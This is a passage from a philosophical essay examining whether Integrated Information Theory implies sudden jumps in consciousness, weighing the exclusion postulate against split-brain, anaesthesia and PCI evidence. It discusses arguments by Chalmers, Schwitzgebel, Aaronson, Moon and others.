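Suppose that an ordinary computer calculates what all the replaced neurons would have done and sends the results to the remaining ones. Tononi and Koch suspect that such a computer would break down into many tiny complexes with a very low Φ. Each neuron transferred to the computer would therefore leave the brain's complex. Φ might fall by small amounts at first, but at some replacement the remaining neurons would lose their last loop, or some smaller set would have a higher Φ than the whole group. The person's experience would then end, although the person would report bright red throughout the process.

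In this version, IIT implies both of the things that Chalmers finds implausible. It allows the false reports because it doesn't tie experience to behaviour. Tononi and Koch accept that a purely feed-forward system could behave exactly like a person and experience nothing. A defender can say that the sudden ending isn't *brute*, because it is explained by a general rule that experience belongs to whichever set has the highest φ_s. This is a fair reply to the complaint that any particular step would be arbitrary. It is less convincing against the complaint about the laws of nature, because under IIT this rule is the law connecting matter with experience, and the discontinuity lies in the rule itself.

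The philosopher Andreas Mogensen gives another reply to Chalmers in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. He assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that the neural activity behind it has a holistic structure, so that its contribution does not divide up neuron by neuron. If both assumptions are true, replacing neurons need not make red look steadily paler. The person could go from being definitely conscious to a state in which there is no fact of the matter about whether they are conscious, and then to being definitely unconscious. No single step would make a vivid experience disappear, and the person would not spend a long stretch definitely seeing pink while reporting red.

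Defenders of IIT can accept the holism, which is close to their own postulate of integration, but not the vagueness. The calculation gives a definite set of complexes at every step, so a person's experience either exists or doesn't. They therefore can't avoid the dilemma as Mogensen does, and must accept that the experience ends suddenly.

### Balls on hills and freezing water

Sudden change is common in nature, which suggests that Chalmers exaggerates how strange it would be. A ball released slightly to the left of a hill's highest point rolls into the valley on the left, but a tiny shift in its starting point can send it into the valley on the right. Continuous physical laws therefore seem able to produce sharply different outcomes from almost identical causes.

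But the ball's path has no jump. Suppose its distance from the top doubles every second. A ball that starts a millionth of a metre away takes about 20 seconds to get a metre away, and one that starts a billionth of a metre away takes about 30. At any fixed time, two balls that started close enough together are still close together, even if they started on opposite sides of the top. The outcome is discontinuous only if we wait as long as it takes for every ball to reach a valley. The same was true of φ at the critical point in Aguilera and Di Paolo's networks.

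Freezing also happens gradually, though it seems a better analogy because ice and water differ in kind. Crystals form in one place and spread, and the water gives off heat as they do, so a half-frozen glass of water is ordinary. Strictly speaking, freezing is discontinuous only in the limit of an infinitely large sample, although physicists describe it as a discontinuity.

Under IIT's exclusion postulate, by contrast, a brain's experience ends as soon as a larger set has more integrated information than the brain, even by a millionth of an ibit. No signal travels from the larger set to the brain, and no process gradually shuts the experience down. The change in which number is larger is enough to end it. In physics, a similar comparison can determine which state is stable, but a mechanism has to bring that state about. Below 0°C, ice is more stable than liquid water because it has a lower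 free energy, but very pure water can stay liquid far below 0°C until something starts a crystal.

A defender can answer that IIT identifies consciousness with the cause-effect structure of a maximum, so losing consciousness was never meant to be a process. A system can stop being a maximum without anything happening to it. Similarly, a mountain stops being the highest in the country when surveyors correct the border to include a higher one, though no force acts on the mountain. This analogy fits better than the ball or the ice. But the mountain is as tall as it was before and has lost only a title. Losing consciousness is supposed to be a much more serious change, and IIT's defenders would agree, since they hold that a conscious system exists for itself in a way that other things don't.

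The analogies therefore show that a small cause can make a large difference in outcome, which few people doubted. None of them is an example of a thing really changing instantly and without a mechanism.

### Whether consciousness can have borderline cases

Another defense of sudden change needs no physical analogy. Many philosophers think that consciousness, unlike baldness, has no borderline cases. Someone can be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, but on this view there either is or isn't something it is like to be a certain creature, and even a dim experience is an experience. If so, any gradual series from an unconscious thing to a conscious one, such as the development of an embryo, must have a first conscious member. Every theory of consciousness would then face the problem of sudden beginnings, and it would be unfair to hold them against IIT.

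When Tononi and Koch call consciousness graded, they mean that its amount can vary. They compare a simple system's experience to the heat in matter at one degree above absolute zero, which is very cold but still contains some heat. Similarly, a small complex in a deeply sleeping brain probably has a Φ slightly above zero, even if the person reports nothing on waking. Such a faint experience isn't a borderline case of consciousness, because it definitely exists.

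However, a sharp boundary between no consciousness and some does not require a jump in amount. If consciousness has to start at a definite point, it could start at almost nothing and grow from there, like the heat in matter warming up from absolute zero. IIT is peculiar in that a rich experience can give way to none at all, or to one with a tiny Φ, when an overlapping system comes to have a higher Φ. The impossibility of borderline cases is no reason to expect such a drop.

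Schwitzgebel also rejects the premise. In a paper defending borderline consciousness, he says there are only four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line somewhere, or some cases are indeterminate. He argues for the last, since few people would accept the first two and a sharp line is hard to believe in. The differences between species, or between stages of an infant's development, come in small steps, and none looks important enough to be the beginning of experience.

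The usual objection to borderline consciousness is that we can't imagine a borderline experience. Schwitzgebel replies that this test is unfair, because we would fail it whether or not borderline cases existed. To imagine an experience is to imagine what it is like, and anything we imagined that way would be a definite experience.

Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson (2025) extend this view to the number of minds. In *Counting Subjects*, they argue that a case can be indeterminate or intermediate between no conscious subject and one, or between one and several. They base this on the complexity of the processes that underlie consciousness. If they are right, a brain with a half-working callosum might contain neither exactly one mind nor exactly two, and Tononi and Koch's all-or-none moment would not exist.

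IIT has an advantage over other theories that draw a sharp line, because it specifies where the line is and why, without having to single out one species or one month of pregnancy. This weakens Schwitzgebel's objection that any line would be arbitrary. But IIT's line is odd, because two internally identical brains can fall on different sides of it if their surroundings differ. Schwitzgebel's point that no small step looks important enough to make the difference applies even more strongly to a step that happens outside the brain.

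### Whether an implausible result counts against a theory

A defender can accept all these results and ask why their strangeness matters. Tononi did something like this in 2014, in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* argued that a large Φ is too easy to get. An expander is a network in which each node has only a few connections, but which can't be split into two large parts without cutting many of them. Simple logic gates connected this way could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing that anyone would call intelligent.

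Tononi agreed that such a device would be conscious. Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi went further and said a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious too. Aaronson estimates that Φ is about √n for a grid of n gates and can be about n for an expander. With a million gates, that is roughly a thousand for the grid and a million for the expander. Gates in a single line have a tiny Φ that doesn't grow with the length of the line. Aaronson therefore observes that going from a line to a grid is apparently enough to create a mind.

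Contrasting a line with a grid makes the change sound more sudden than it is. Tononi and Koch attribute a little experience even to a light sensor connected to one memory element, so on their view a line with a small positive Φ could be slightly conscious. One could also turn a stack of lines into a grid gradually, by strengthening the connections between them. Φ might jump along the way, but the contrast doesn't show whether it would.

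Tononi and Koch disagree with Aaronson about what to do with a result like the conscious grid. They propose testing the theory first in cases where we are fairly sure what is conscious, such as people who are awake, asleep or under anaesthesia, and then extending it to cases where we aren't. On this approach, we learn from the theory whether a grid is conscious, even if the answer is surprising. Aaronson thinks that a theory of which things are conscious has to get the clearest cases right, because these cases give the word "conscious" its meaning. If the theory implies that a featureless grid is more conscious than a person, he would conclude that it is a theory of something other than consciousness.

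Both approaches are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on how clear a case seems. Few people have a settled basis for judging grids of logic gates. Schwitzgebel's original worry about neurons dying has a stronger basis because it starts from the apparent stability of our own experience, and Tononi also treats our own experience as the best evidence.

Some intuitions can be set aside because they don't single out IIT. Aaronson says he can imagine beings with a Φ a trillion times higher than ours and no experience, but he points out that this argument doesn't depend on the details of Φ and would work equally well against any physical account of why consciousness exists. The complaint that consciousness has to begin at some exact point likewise applies to every theory without borderline cases. But the complaint that strengthening a connection outside my head could end my experience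 depends on exclusion, so it is an objection to IIT and to any other theory with a similar rule.

Schwitzgebel noticed in 2012 that Tononi supported exclusion partly by appealing to the intuition that it would be absurd for a third mind to arise when two people talk. Yet Tononi also attributed experience to photodiodes, which seems absurd to most people too. If the theory can be right despite that implausible result, the implausibility of a third mind isn't evidence for exclusion. Exclusion then has to rest on Tononi and Koch's other, much more abstract argument that letting overlapping systems all be conscious would count the same causes several times.

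The callosal case is easier to judge than the conscious grid, because the fibres are real and the people concerned can describe their experience. Tononi and Koch present it as a possible strength, on the principle that a theory gains support when its unexpected predictions prove correct. This prediction is certainly unexpected, but testing it would require studying brains in which the connection between the hemispheres is weakened or partly cut.

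## What evidence from brains can show

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to control severe epilepsy, and occasionally leave a small part of it in place. Studying these patients is the closest thing to the experiment needed to test Tononi and Koch's prediction. It is also relevant to Schwitzgebel's premise that experience stays much the same when a brain changes a little.

### A callosum cut almost through

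Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested four adults who had had a callosotomy. Three had no callosal fibres left. The fourth, BT, still had about 1 cm of the splenium, the rear end of the callosum. In some trials one hemisphere handled both the stimulus and the response, and in others the information had to cross from one hemisphere to the other.

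In one test, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient showed where, either on the same hand or at the matching place on the other. In another, patients named objects by feel. Naming an object in the left hand requires information to cross from the right hemisphere, which receives touch signals from that hand, to the left hemisphere, which controls speech.

| Patient | Callosum left | Touch shown on same hand | Touch shown on other hand | Objects named, right hand | Objects named, left hand |
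|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | about 1 cm | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/5 | 4/5 |
| NR | none | 7/8 | 3/8 | 5/5 | 3/5 |
| TJ | none | 26/26 | 4/30 | 6/6 | 0/1 |
| LJ | none | 3/4 | 0/3 | 4/5 | 1/5 |

Guessing would give 20 or 25% correct. The splenium mainly serves vision, so Bekir and colleagues expected BT to fail the touch tests, but he passed every test. Brain scans were consistent with his performance. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) found that activity in the two hemispheres stayed widely correlated in patients with partial cuts, and that this correlation was severely disrupted only after complete cuts.

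Koch thinks these patients support IIT. In an abstract for *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), a Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium on split brains, he repeats the prediction that severing a few axons will at some point turn one mind into two. He says BT still has one mind.

The results fit that prediction but hardly test it. No patient in this group falls between no fibres and 1 cm of them, so function might collapse at a single fibre or fade over several millimetres. Bekir and colleagues do suggest a threshold, but for the brain's ability to reorganise itself, because an earlier patient who may have had a smaller remnant failed some tests. They first tested BT 70 months after surgery, whereas earlier reports describe selective deficits in splenium-only patients two to six months after surgery. Losing some kinds of transfer while keeping others looks at least as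 much like gradual loss as a sudden split.

IIT itself raises another difficulty. Showing which of five fingers someone touched takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, which a very thin connection could carry between two separate minds, as speech does. Tononi and Koch hold that two people in conversation remain two minds, so they can't infer that BT has one mind merely because his hemispheres can pass each other the answers.

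The scoring also makes the contrast look sharper than it is. NR named three of five objects with his left hand, which counts as chance (p = 0.058), while BT named four of five, which counts as success (p = 0.007). A difference of one object is therefore enough to change the result from "disconnected" to "connected". The touch tests show a much clearer difference, but several of the other tests used only a few trials.

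Even completely severing the corpus callosum may not create two minds. Edward de Haan, another speaker at the symposium, reports that two such patients could respond to stimuli anywhere in the visual field with either hand or in speech, but couldn't compare stimuli across the two halves of the field. He concludes that the operation divides perception without necessarily creating two conscious agents. Michael Miller, who worked with Bekir, found no such unified control in the newer patients, even with eye-tracking. One explanation for the disagreement is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up hints from movements the other makes.

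*Split-Brain* (2020), a review, judged the evidence too weak to settle whether split-brain patients have one consciousness or two, and raised the possibility of an intermediate answer. Even a complete callosotomy leaves some pathways between the hemispheres intact. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* (2024) describes networks that still span both hemispheres after the surgery, probably through structures below the cortex. Under IIT, the number of consciousnesses depends on whether those pathways give the whole brain a higher φ_s than either hemisphere, which nobody can calculate.

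TJ's case shows why asking the patient doesn't help much. She said she felt nothing in her left hand, yet that hand could accurately show where the experimenter had touched it. Her answers reflected what her left hemisphere had access to, so the experimenter could not learn from them whether there was a second conscious subject in her brain.

### Going under and coming round

Anaesthesia has an advantage over surgery because an experimenter can raise and lower the dose in small steps. If consciousness depended only on how much drug was in the brain, it should disappear and return at the same concentration.

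Friedman and colleagues (2010), in *A Conserved Behavioral State Barrier Impedes Transitions between Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness and Wakefulness*, tested this in flies and mice with several anaesthetics. The animals stopped responding at higher doses than those at which they responded again as the dose fell, and differences in how the body absorbs and clears the drugs did not fully explain the gap. Some single-gene mutations widened the gap, and others closed it. Friedman and colleagues call the brain's resistance to changing state "neural inertia". At a dose between the two thresholds, an animal may be awake or anaesthetised, depending on which state it was in before.

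The dose-response curves were steeper on the way down than on the way up, but curves for a group of animals can't show whether any one animal changes abruptly. Suppose each mouse becomes unresponsive abruptly, at its own dose, and these doses are spread evenly between 0.8% and 1.0% of the inhaled gas. Half the mice are then unresponsive at 0.9%, and the group's curve rises smoothly even though no mouse is ever partly responsive. A steeper curve would mean only that the mice had more similar thresholds.

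Recordings from individual brains avoid this problem. *Characterization of Phase Transition in the Thalamocortical System* (2012) tracked an oscillation between the thalamus and the cortex. The drug concentration was higher when consciousness was lost than when it returned, and the oscillation changed more slowly during recovery. If the oscillation reflects vigilance, which was an assumption of the study, this suggests that consciousness is lost more abruptly than it returns.

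The gap between thresholds is less well established in people. *Differences between natural sleep and the anesthetic state* (2020) describes a human study in which the slow brain waves of anaesthesia persisted during emergence, even at very low doses. But *Electroencephalographic Evidence for Individual Neural Inertia in Mice That Decreases With Time* (2022) describes the human findings as variable and reports that the effect in mice weakens with time. *The Inert Brain* (2021) explains the lag as a form of sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking. A groggy person might be conscious for some time before being able to respond.

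Anesthesia studies usually use unresponsiveness as their endpoint because researchers can observe it in any species. Sanders and Maze (2013), in *Take Off, Landing, and Fly Anesthesia*, defend this choice for the same reason but distinguish unresponsiveness from unconsciousness, amnesia, and "disconnection", in which a person is unaware of the surroundings. The distinction matters because people under ketamine may have vivid experiences without responding, according to *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025), whereas propofol and xenon typically produce unconsciousness resembling dreamless sleep.

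Neither an abrupt change nor a gap between thresholds would be much evidence about whether Φ is continuous. Two brains at the same dose can be in different states of activity, so their Φ can differ even if Φ is continuous. A sudden collapse may also be a fast but continuous change in activity. Evidence of a discontinuity would be a jump in experience that remained as the change in activity shrank, and none of the experiments tested for one.

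### Losing neurons slowly

Ageing seems to offer the simplest support for Schwitzgebel's premise. In *Neocortical neuron number in humans*, Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997) counted neurons in the brains of people who had died between the ages of 20 and 90, and estimated that the neocortex loses about 10% of its neurons over that span. For someone who starts with 20 billion, that is nearly one neuron a second. Yet older people don't describe a sudden collapse in their experience.

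This makes large, noticeable crashes implausible in ordinary life. It is weaker evidence that the amount of experience is stable, because the study compared different people after death and did not measure experience. A person who lost a third of their experience over forty years might be unable to tell. Brains also adapt as they lose cells, so ageing changes more than the number of neurons.

Callosotomy is a harsher test. *An information integration theory of consciousness* says that the speaking hemisphere doesn't seem to suffer any major impairment of consciousness after the operation. But on IIT, if the brain does split, that hemisphere's complex has roughly half the units that the undivided brain had. In Mayeux's ring, going from forty units to twenty divides the guaranteed minimum for Φ by more than 10³⁸. These minimums are for an artificial network, and brains may scale quite differently.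 But if brains scale even remotely like the ring, the speaking hemisphere loses nearly all of its Φ without any apparent major impairment of consciousness.

A defender of IIT can reply that, according to the theory, reports needn't track Φ. This is consistent, but the defender then can't rely too heavily on reports elsewhere, and the best-known evidence for IIT depends on them.

### An echo from the cortex

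The evidence comes from the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. To measure it, a coil held against the head produces a magnetic pulse that makes neurons in a patch of cortex fire, and electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical response. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, say that the pulse is typically 1 to 3 tesla and that a clean recording usually requires averaging the responses to more than 100 pulses.

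The researchers then estimate which areas responded and when. They fill a table with a 1 wherever the response at a given place and time is statistically significant and a 0 everywhere else, and compress it with the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, which looks for repeated patterns much as a program for zipping files does. If c is the number of distinct patterns, L the number of entries and p the proportion of 1s,

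$$\mathrm{PCI}=\frac{c\,\log_2 L}{L\,H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The denominator of PCI corrects for the size of the table and for how active the brain was. A response that stays local or spreads everywhere in the same form compresses well, so its PCI is low. PCI is high only when the response is both widespread and varied, which is why researchers inspired by IIT wanted to measure it.

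In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto and colleagues (2016) first calibrated the index on 150 healthy volunteers and brain-injured patients who could say whether they had been conscious. Their states included wakefulness, unconsciousness and "disconnected" consciousness, such as dreaming. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious cases without error.

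Casarotto and colleagues then tested 81 patients who couldn't communicate. Of these, 38 were in a minimally conscious state, meaning that they showed slight but purposeful behaviour, and the cutoff classed 36 of them as conscious. The other 43 were in a vegetative state, meaning that they were awake but showed no such behaviour, and the cutoff classed 9 of them as conscious. Those nine may have a capacity for consciousness that they can't express, but there is no independent way to check. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, applied the same cutoff to a new group and got similar results, with 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 vegetative ones classed as conscious.

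A perfect cutoff doesn't show that there is a jump. Casarotto and colleagues compared states that were far apart to begin with, and did not take one brain slowly across the boundary. When two groups don't overlap, any cutoff in the gap between them separates them equally well, so nothing special has to happen in a brain at 0.31. Doctors define a fever with a similar kind of cutoff. When assessing consciousness, they could reasonably choose a lower cutoff if they thought that overlooking a conscious patient was worse than judging an unconscious patient to be conscious.

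The gap also narrowed as the samples grew. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* quotes figures from Casali and colleagues in which vegetative patients scored between 0.19 and 0.31 and minimally conscious patients between 0.32 and 0.49. In the larger study, some vegetative patients scored as high as people known to be conscious.

PCI isn't strictly continuous either. A tiny change in voltage can turn a 0 into a 1 and alter the number of patterns. With 62 rows and 300 columns, one extra pattern changes the index by about 0.001, so PCI is smooth for practical purposes.

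### Why a smooth proxy leaves Φ open

Even if PCI is smooth and follows consciousness, Barrett and colleagues deny that this shows Φ is smooth, because PCI is a *proxy* for Φ and not an *approximation* to it. One quantity approximates another only if both are well defined and there is a limit on how far apart they can be. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's for a rocket's path, since physicists can calculate the largest possible error. Gross domestic product is often a useful proxy for living standards, but no formula connects the two.

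The difference matters a great deal for continuity. Suppose that a measure P always stays within ε of Φ. For any two brains x and y,

$$|\Phi(x)-\Phi(y)|\le 2\varepsilon+|P(x)-P(y)|$$

If a continuous function P approximates Φ to within ε, then Φ can't jump by more than 2ε, because the difference between P(x) and P(y) vanishes as y approaches x. A proxy has no such error bound, so its smoothness doesn't show that the jumps in Φ are small. No bound can be given for a brain at present, because Φ itself isn't defined there.

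PCI also leaves out the steps that cause the largest jumps. It doesn't search for a minimum partition or compare overlapping sets of units, so it has nothing corresponding to exclusion. If a larger system came to have a higher φ_s than someone's brain, a magnetic pulse would still produce almost the same response in that brain. According to Barrett and colleagues, measures of this kind reflect at most two of the six axioms. They mention logic-gate networks in which researchers have related PCI to an earlier version of Φ, but these only illustrate that the two can correlate.

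Barrett and colleagues still regard the PCI results as encouraging for IIT. They distinguish a "strong" form of the theory, which identifies consciousness with its mathematical quantities, from a "weak" form, which looks for measurable brain properties that accompany consciousness. The results support the weak form, and arguably also rival theories, but the dispute over jumps concerns the strong form.

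The largest direct test of IIT against a rival didn't address continuity. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an adversarial collaboration in *Nature*, in which supporters of IIT and of global neuronal workspace theory agreed in advance on conflicting predictions. The consortium showed clearly visible images to 256 people and recorded their brain activity. It found neither the lasting synchronisation at the back of the cortex that IIT had predicted nor the general burst of frontal activity that the rival theory had predicted when an image disappeared. The consortium studied where and for how long the brain represents what a person sees, and did not gradually weaken any connection or calculate Φ.

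### What to vary, and what to measure

A better test would change one brain in small steps, in both directions, and wait at each step until its activity settled. After each step, researchers would measure responsiveness and PCI, then wake the person and ask what they had just experienced. They would repeat the series with smaller steps near any sudden change. If halving the step keeps halving the change, the transition is steep but continuous, whereas if the change stays the same size, a jump becomes more likely, though no experiment can make the steps infinitely small.

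Sedation is the most practical way to do this. *REcovery from DEXmedetomidine-Induced Unresponsiveness (REDEX)* (2025), a protocol for a pilot trial in healthy volunteers, includes some of what is needed. Its main outcome is the time people take to respond again, and it discusses PCI as a way to assess consciousness before they respond. According to the protocol, the effect of repeated dexmedetomidine sedation on such measures is unknown.

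Surgeons sometimes cut the callosum in two operations, so researchers could also test the same patient before, between and after them. They would need more demanding tasks than naming a finger to measure how much the hemispheres can share. They would also need far more trials, because by a standard power calculation, telling 90% accuracy from 70% takes about 60 trials in each condition, and most of the bedside tests had ten or fewer.

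Even this experiment might not detect the jump that IIT predicts, since the patient's brain signals and behaviour should barely differ on either side of the split. A sudden change in behaviour would therefore suggest a sudden change in brain activity, which other theories could explain just as well. To make the experiment a test of IIT, the theory's supporters would first have to calculate the number of fibres at which the split occurs, at least for a realistic model of the two hemispheres, and then name something measurable that should differ on either side of it.

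## Whether the axioms require the jumps

No experiment has shown that consciousness jumps where Φ does, so a defender of IIT needs another reason to accept the jumps. The obvious reason is that they follow from the axioms. If experience has the six properties on Tononi's list, and those properties lead to a measure that jumps, we should believe in the jumps however odd they seem. But if the jumps come from something else, such as a convenient way of comparing cuts, one could remove them and keep the theory.

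IIT's proponents don't claim to deduce the measure from the axioms. Albantakis and colleagues call the step from axioms to postulates an "inference to a good explanation", which they judge by criteria such as simplicity, coherence and scope. Two principles that are not among the axioms help turn the postulates into formulas. The principle of maximal existence is that what exists is what exists the most, and the principle of minimal existence is that nothing exists more than the least it exists.

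### Which rule each jump comes from

The search for the worst cut comes from the integration axiom. Marshall and colleagues reason that if an experience is one whole, the system behind it can exist as one system only as much as it does across its weakest link. The jumps come from normalising the losses, not from taking this minimum. Marshall and colleagues normalise so that the choice of cut won't depend on the number or size of the parts. That aim is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the axiom, which is only that experience is irreducible to separate experiences.

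The normalisation even fits badly with the principle of minimal existence. In the three-unit ring with one weak copy, φ_s is 1.32 just above the point where it jumps, although the least damaging cut, severing A's inputs, loses only 0.53 ibits. Taken literally, the principle would give 0.53 on both sides of that point, so there would be no jump. A defender can answer that "weakest" should mean weakest for its size. That reading is reasonable, but the axiom doesn't contain it.

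The tie rule makes the φ_s of the copying pair halve at the slightest noise. Marshall and colleagues present it as an extension of the opposite principle, the principle of maximal existence.

The information axiom, that each experience is specific, is a more plausible source of jumps. Its postulate requires a system to select one cause state and one effect state. The selection can switch, as it did when the Φ of a two-unit network fell from 2.55 to zero. But IIT 3.0 also had an information axiom, and that version of the theory used whole probability distributions over past and future states. A particular distribution is just as specific as a particular state, so the axiom allows a system to select a single state but doesn't require it.

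Exclusion explains why one set of units wins, but not why the sets compete on φ_s when Φ measures the winner's consciousness. The order of the postulates explains that. IIT 4.0 applies composition, which brings in distinctions and relations, only after exclusion has selected the winner. In Tononi and Koch's 2014 list, composition came second and exclusion last, and in that year's version of the theory the sets competed with their whole structures. The two lists contain almost the same features of experience. Moving composition to the end allows a tiny change in φ_s to replace a Φ of 10,000 with a Φ of 4.

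Exclusion would still cause jumps if all these choices were reversed, so that sets competed on the same continuous quantity that measured their consciousness. In the four-unit model of a divided brain, each pair and the whole network have a φ_s of about 0.595 at the moment of merger. If φ_s were the amount of consciousness, two minds with 0.595 each would be replaced by one mind with 0.595. The highest value wouldn't jump, but the total would halve, and both original minds would end without fading first. A better formula can't prevent this as long as overlapping sets exclude each other, so the case for the jumps depends largely on the case for exclusion.

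### The case for a single winner

That case starts from the axiom that experience is definite. In an example from Albantakis and colleagues, someone wakes up in a white bedroom and sees the scene in front of them. They don't experience less, such as only the left side of the scene, or more, such as the wall behind their head. The argument is that if the experience has a border, the set of units underlying it must have one too.

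This leaves open where the border is. Marshall and colleagues answer that question with the principle of maximal existence. Under this principle, when several sets overlap, only the one that exists most as an irreducible whole exists, and they take that to be the set with the highest φ_s.

Tononi also appeals to Occam's razor, arguing that it is simpler to posit one maximally irreducible structure than many overlapping ones that would make no further difference (quoted in Blackmon, 2021, *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*). For example, if A, B and C together determine what happens next, treating AB, BC and ABC as three separate causes would count the same influence several times.

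*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) points out that complexes could overlap in versions of integrated information theory before 3.0. So Tononi worked for years from much the same view of experience without concluding that conscious systems can't overlap.

### Whether the axiom leads to the postulate

Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, accepts that people have one experience at a time but thinks that exclusion stretches this fact beyond its meaning. Following Schwitzgebel, he regards exclusion as an ad hoc repair, since without it the theory would make the United States conscious. He also considers it untestable, because nobody could know whether they were part of another conscious entity. (Cerullo's main target is something else, which he calls "information exclusion". This is the idea that an experience gets its character by ruling out a huge number of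 alternatives. It belongs to the information axiom, so refuting it would not remove the winner-takes-all rule.)

Exclusion could be ad hoc and still be true. The limits of introspection are a stronger objection to it. Suppose, as Blackmon does, that a brain contains many overlapping minds. Each one introspects, finds a single experience with definite contents, and concludes that it's alone. The person in the white bedroom would therefore have the same evidence whether or not exclusion was true. Their experience can be definite without being the only one in their brain.

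The philosopher Tim Bayne criticized the axioms more generally in 2018, arguing that some aren't self-evident and others are too thin to determine what a physical system must be like. Exclusion, which Barrett and colleagues accept as a reasonable assumption, is open to the first objection. Integration is open to the second, because it doesn't determine how to compare cuts of different sizes.

Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, tries to find exactly where the derivation of exclusion fails. He finds no such failure with the information axiom. If experience is informative, whatever contributes to it should carry information, because it's hard to see how something uninformative could contribute. The exclusion axiom doesn't support a similar inference, because a group of neurons could have several irreducible causes while the experience remained single and definite. Moon thinks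 IIT's view of existence can explain why a sole cause would have to be the most irreducible candidate, but not why there is only one. Occam's razor doesn't explain this either, because it only rules out unnecessary causes, and two might be necessary.

The principle of maximal existence supplies the missing claim, but without an argument for it. If existence comes in degrees, one would expect a set with a lower φ_s to exist to a lower degree. Something more is needed to show that it doesn't exist at all.

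Moon offers his own argument to fill the gap. Suppose one group of neurons specifies two causes at once, one contributing red to Mary's visual field and the other blue. If both colours belong to one experience, they are superimposed in the same place and the experience isn't definite. If they belong to two experiences, those experiences share neurons, and Moon expects them to blend, as when people with synaesthesia hear colours. Either way exclusion fails, so each group of neurons must specify only one cause.

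The argument is weakest in the case of two experiences. Two minds could perhaps share neurons while each had definite contents of its own, just as two committees can share a member and reach different decisions. Moon's argument also concerns the causes that a group of neurons specifies *within* a system, so if it works, it supports choosing one purview for each distinction but not one complex among overlapping sets.

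Exclusion also fails to make experience definite when the best candidates tie. When causes tied in IIT 3.0, the theory did not determine which of them entered the experience. This is the "underdetermination" in Moon's title. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* describes a similar tie between whole levels of description, with neurons and cerebral lobes both reaching the maximum Φ. IIT 4.0 has rules for ties, such as excluding both tied systems because neither is definite, but nobody could discover these rules by examining their own experience. Many of the jumps occur at ties, where the axiom gives no guidance about what should happen.

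The choice of grain creates a conflict between IIT and a philosophical view that might otherwise support it. Mørch's *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?* considers the view that consciousness is the inner nature of the things that physics describes only by their relations. The main difficulty for this view is explaining how the simple minds of particles combine into a mind like ours. Exclusion seems to help because it specifies when a whole becomes conscious and its parts stop being conscious separately.

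Under IIT, a brain's experience probably has the structure of a coarse description, in neurons and milliseconds, and exclusion rules out any other experience at the level of particles. The fine detail of the physical structure therefore seems to have no inner nature. Mørch proposes changing either the exclusion postulate or the rule for choosing a grain. She doesn't want to abolish exclusion, but either change could affect the jumps that occur when one grain's integrated information comes to exceed another's.

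### The current statement of the theory

Tononi's group has kept exclusion. In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) define a complex as a set of units whose power over itself is maximally irreducible. They write that the entire account follows from five essential properties of experience, translated into causal terms, without further ingredients. That claim is hard to reconcile with the theory's two principles of existence, its division by the number of connections, and its rules for ties.

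Their list of seven criteria for a good explanation provides a better defence. The criteria are scope, synthesis, specificity, self-consistency, consistency with the rest of science, simplicity and scientific validation. By these standards, exclusion could be justified without being self-evident, as part of a theory that explains a great deal, such as why the cerebellum doesn't support consciousness despite having four times as many neurons as the cortex and thalamus. But the cerebellum is evidence for integration more than for exclusion. A theory that let every integrated set be conscious could equally predict that the cerebellum's largely independent, feed-forward modules don't form one big mind.

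The specificity criterion also makes it harder to dismiss the jumps as artefacts. Grasso and colleagues propose a one-to-one match between an experience and its cause-effect structure, so changing any distinction or relation should change the experience in a specific way. If a small change in φ_s makes a complex's whole structure disappear, they have to accept that the experience disappears too.

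The status of the axioms also came up in a 2025 exchange in *Nature Neuroscience*. A group of critics, writing as "IIT-Concerned", argued that IIT is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and colleagues replied that a theory can start from consciousness itself and still make testable predictions. Barrett and colleagues think that researchers who doubt whether the axioms are self-evident have sometimes misread them. The critics have a strong point about exclusion for now, because replacing one mind with another would leave behaviour almost unchanged. The rest of the theory may still be testable, since its predictions about what happens to experience when neurons go silent or stop working don't depend on exclusion.

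### Two identical pairs

Exclusion has the further consequence that two physically identical systems can differ in whether they are conscious. Fallon and Blackmon (2021), in *IIT’s Scientific Counter-Revolution*, call the argument for this the placement argument. Schwitzgebel's case of changed surroundings compares one system before and after a change, whereas this argument compares two systems side by side:

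1. A, B and C form a complex, so the pair AB isn't conscious.
2. Someone builds AB*, an exact physical duplicate of AB, and connects it to simple devices that send it the same signals that AB receives, at the same times.
3. AB* doesn't overlap any set with more integrated information, so AB* is conscious.
4. AB and AB* are physically alike and go through the same states, yet only AB* is conscious.

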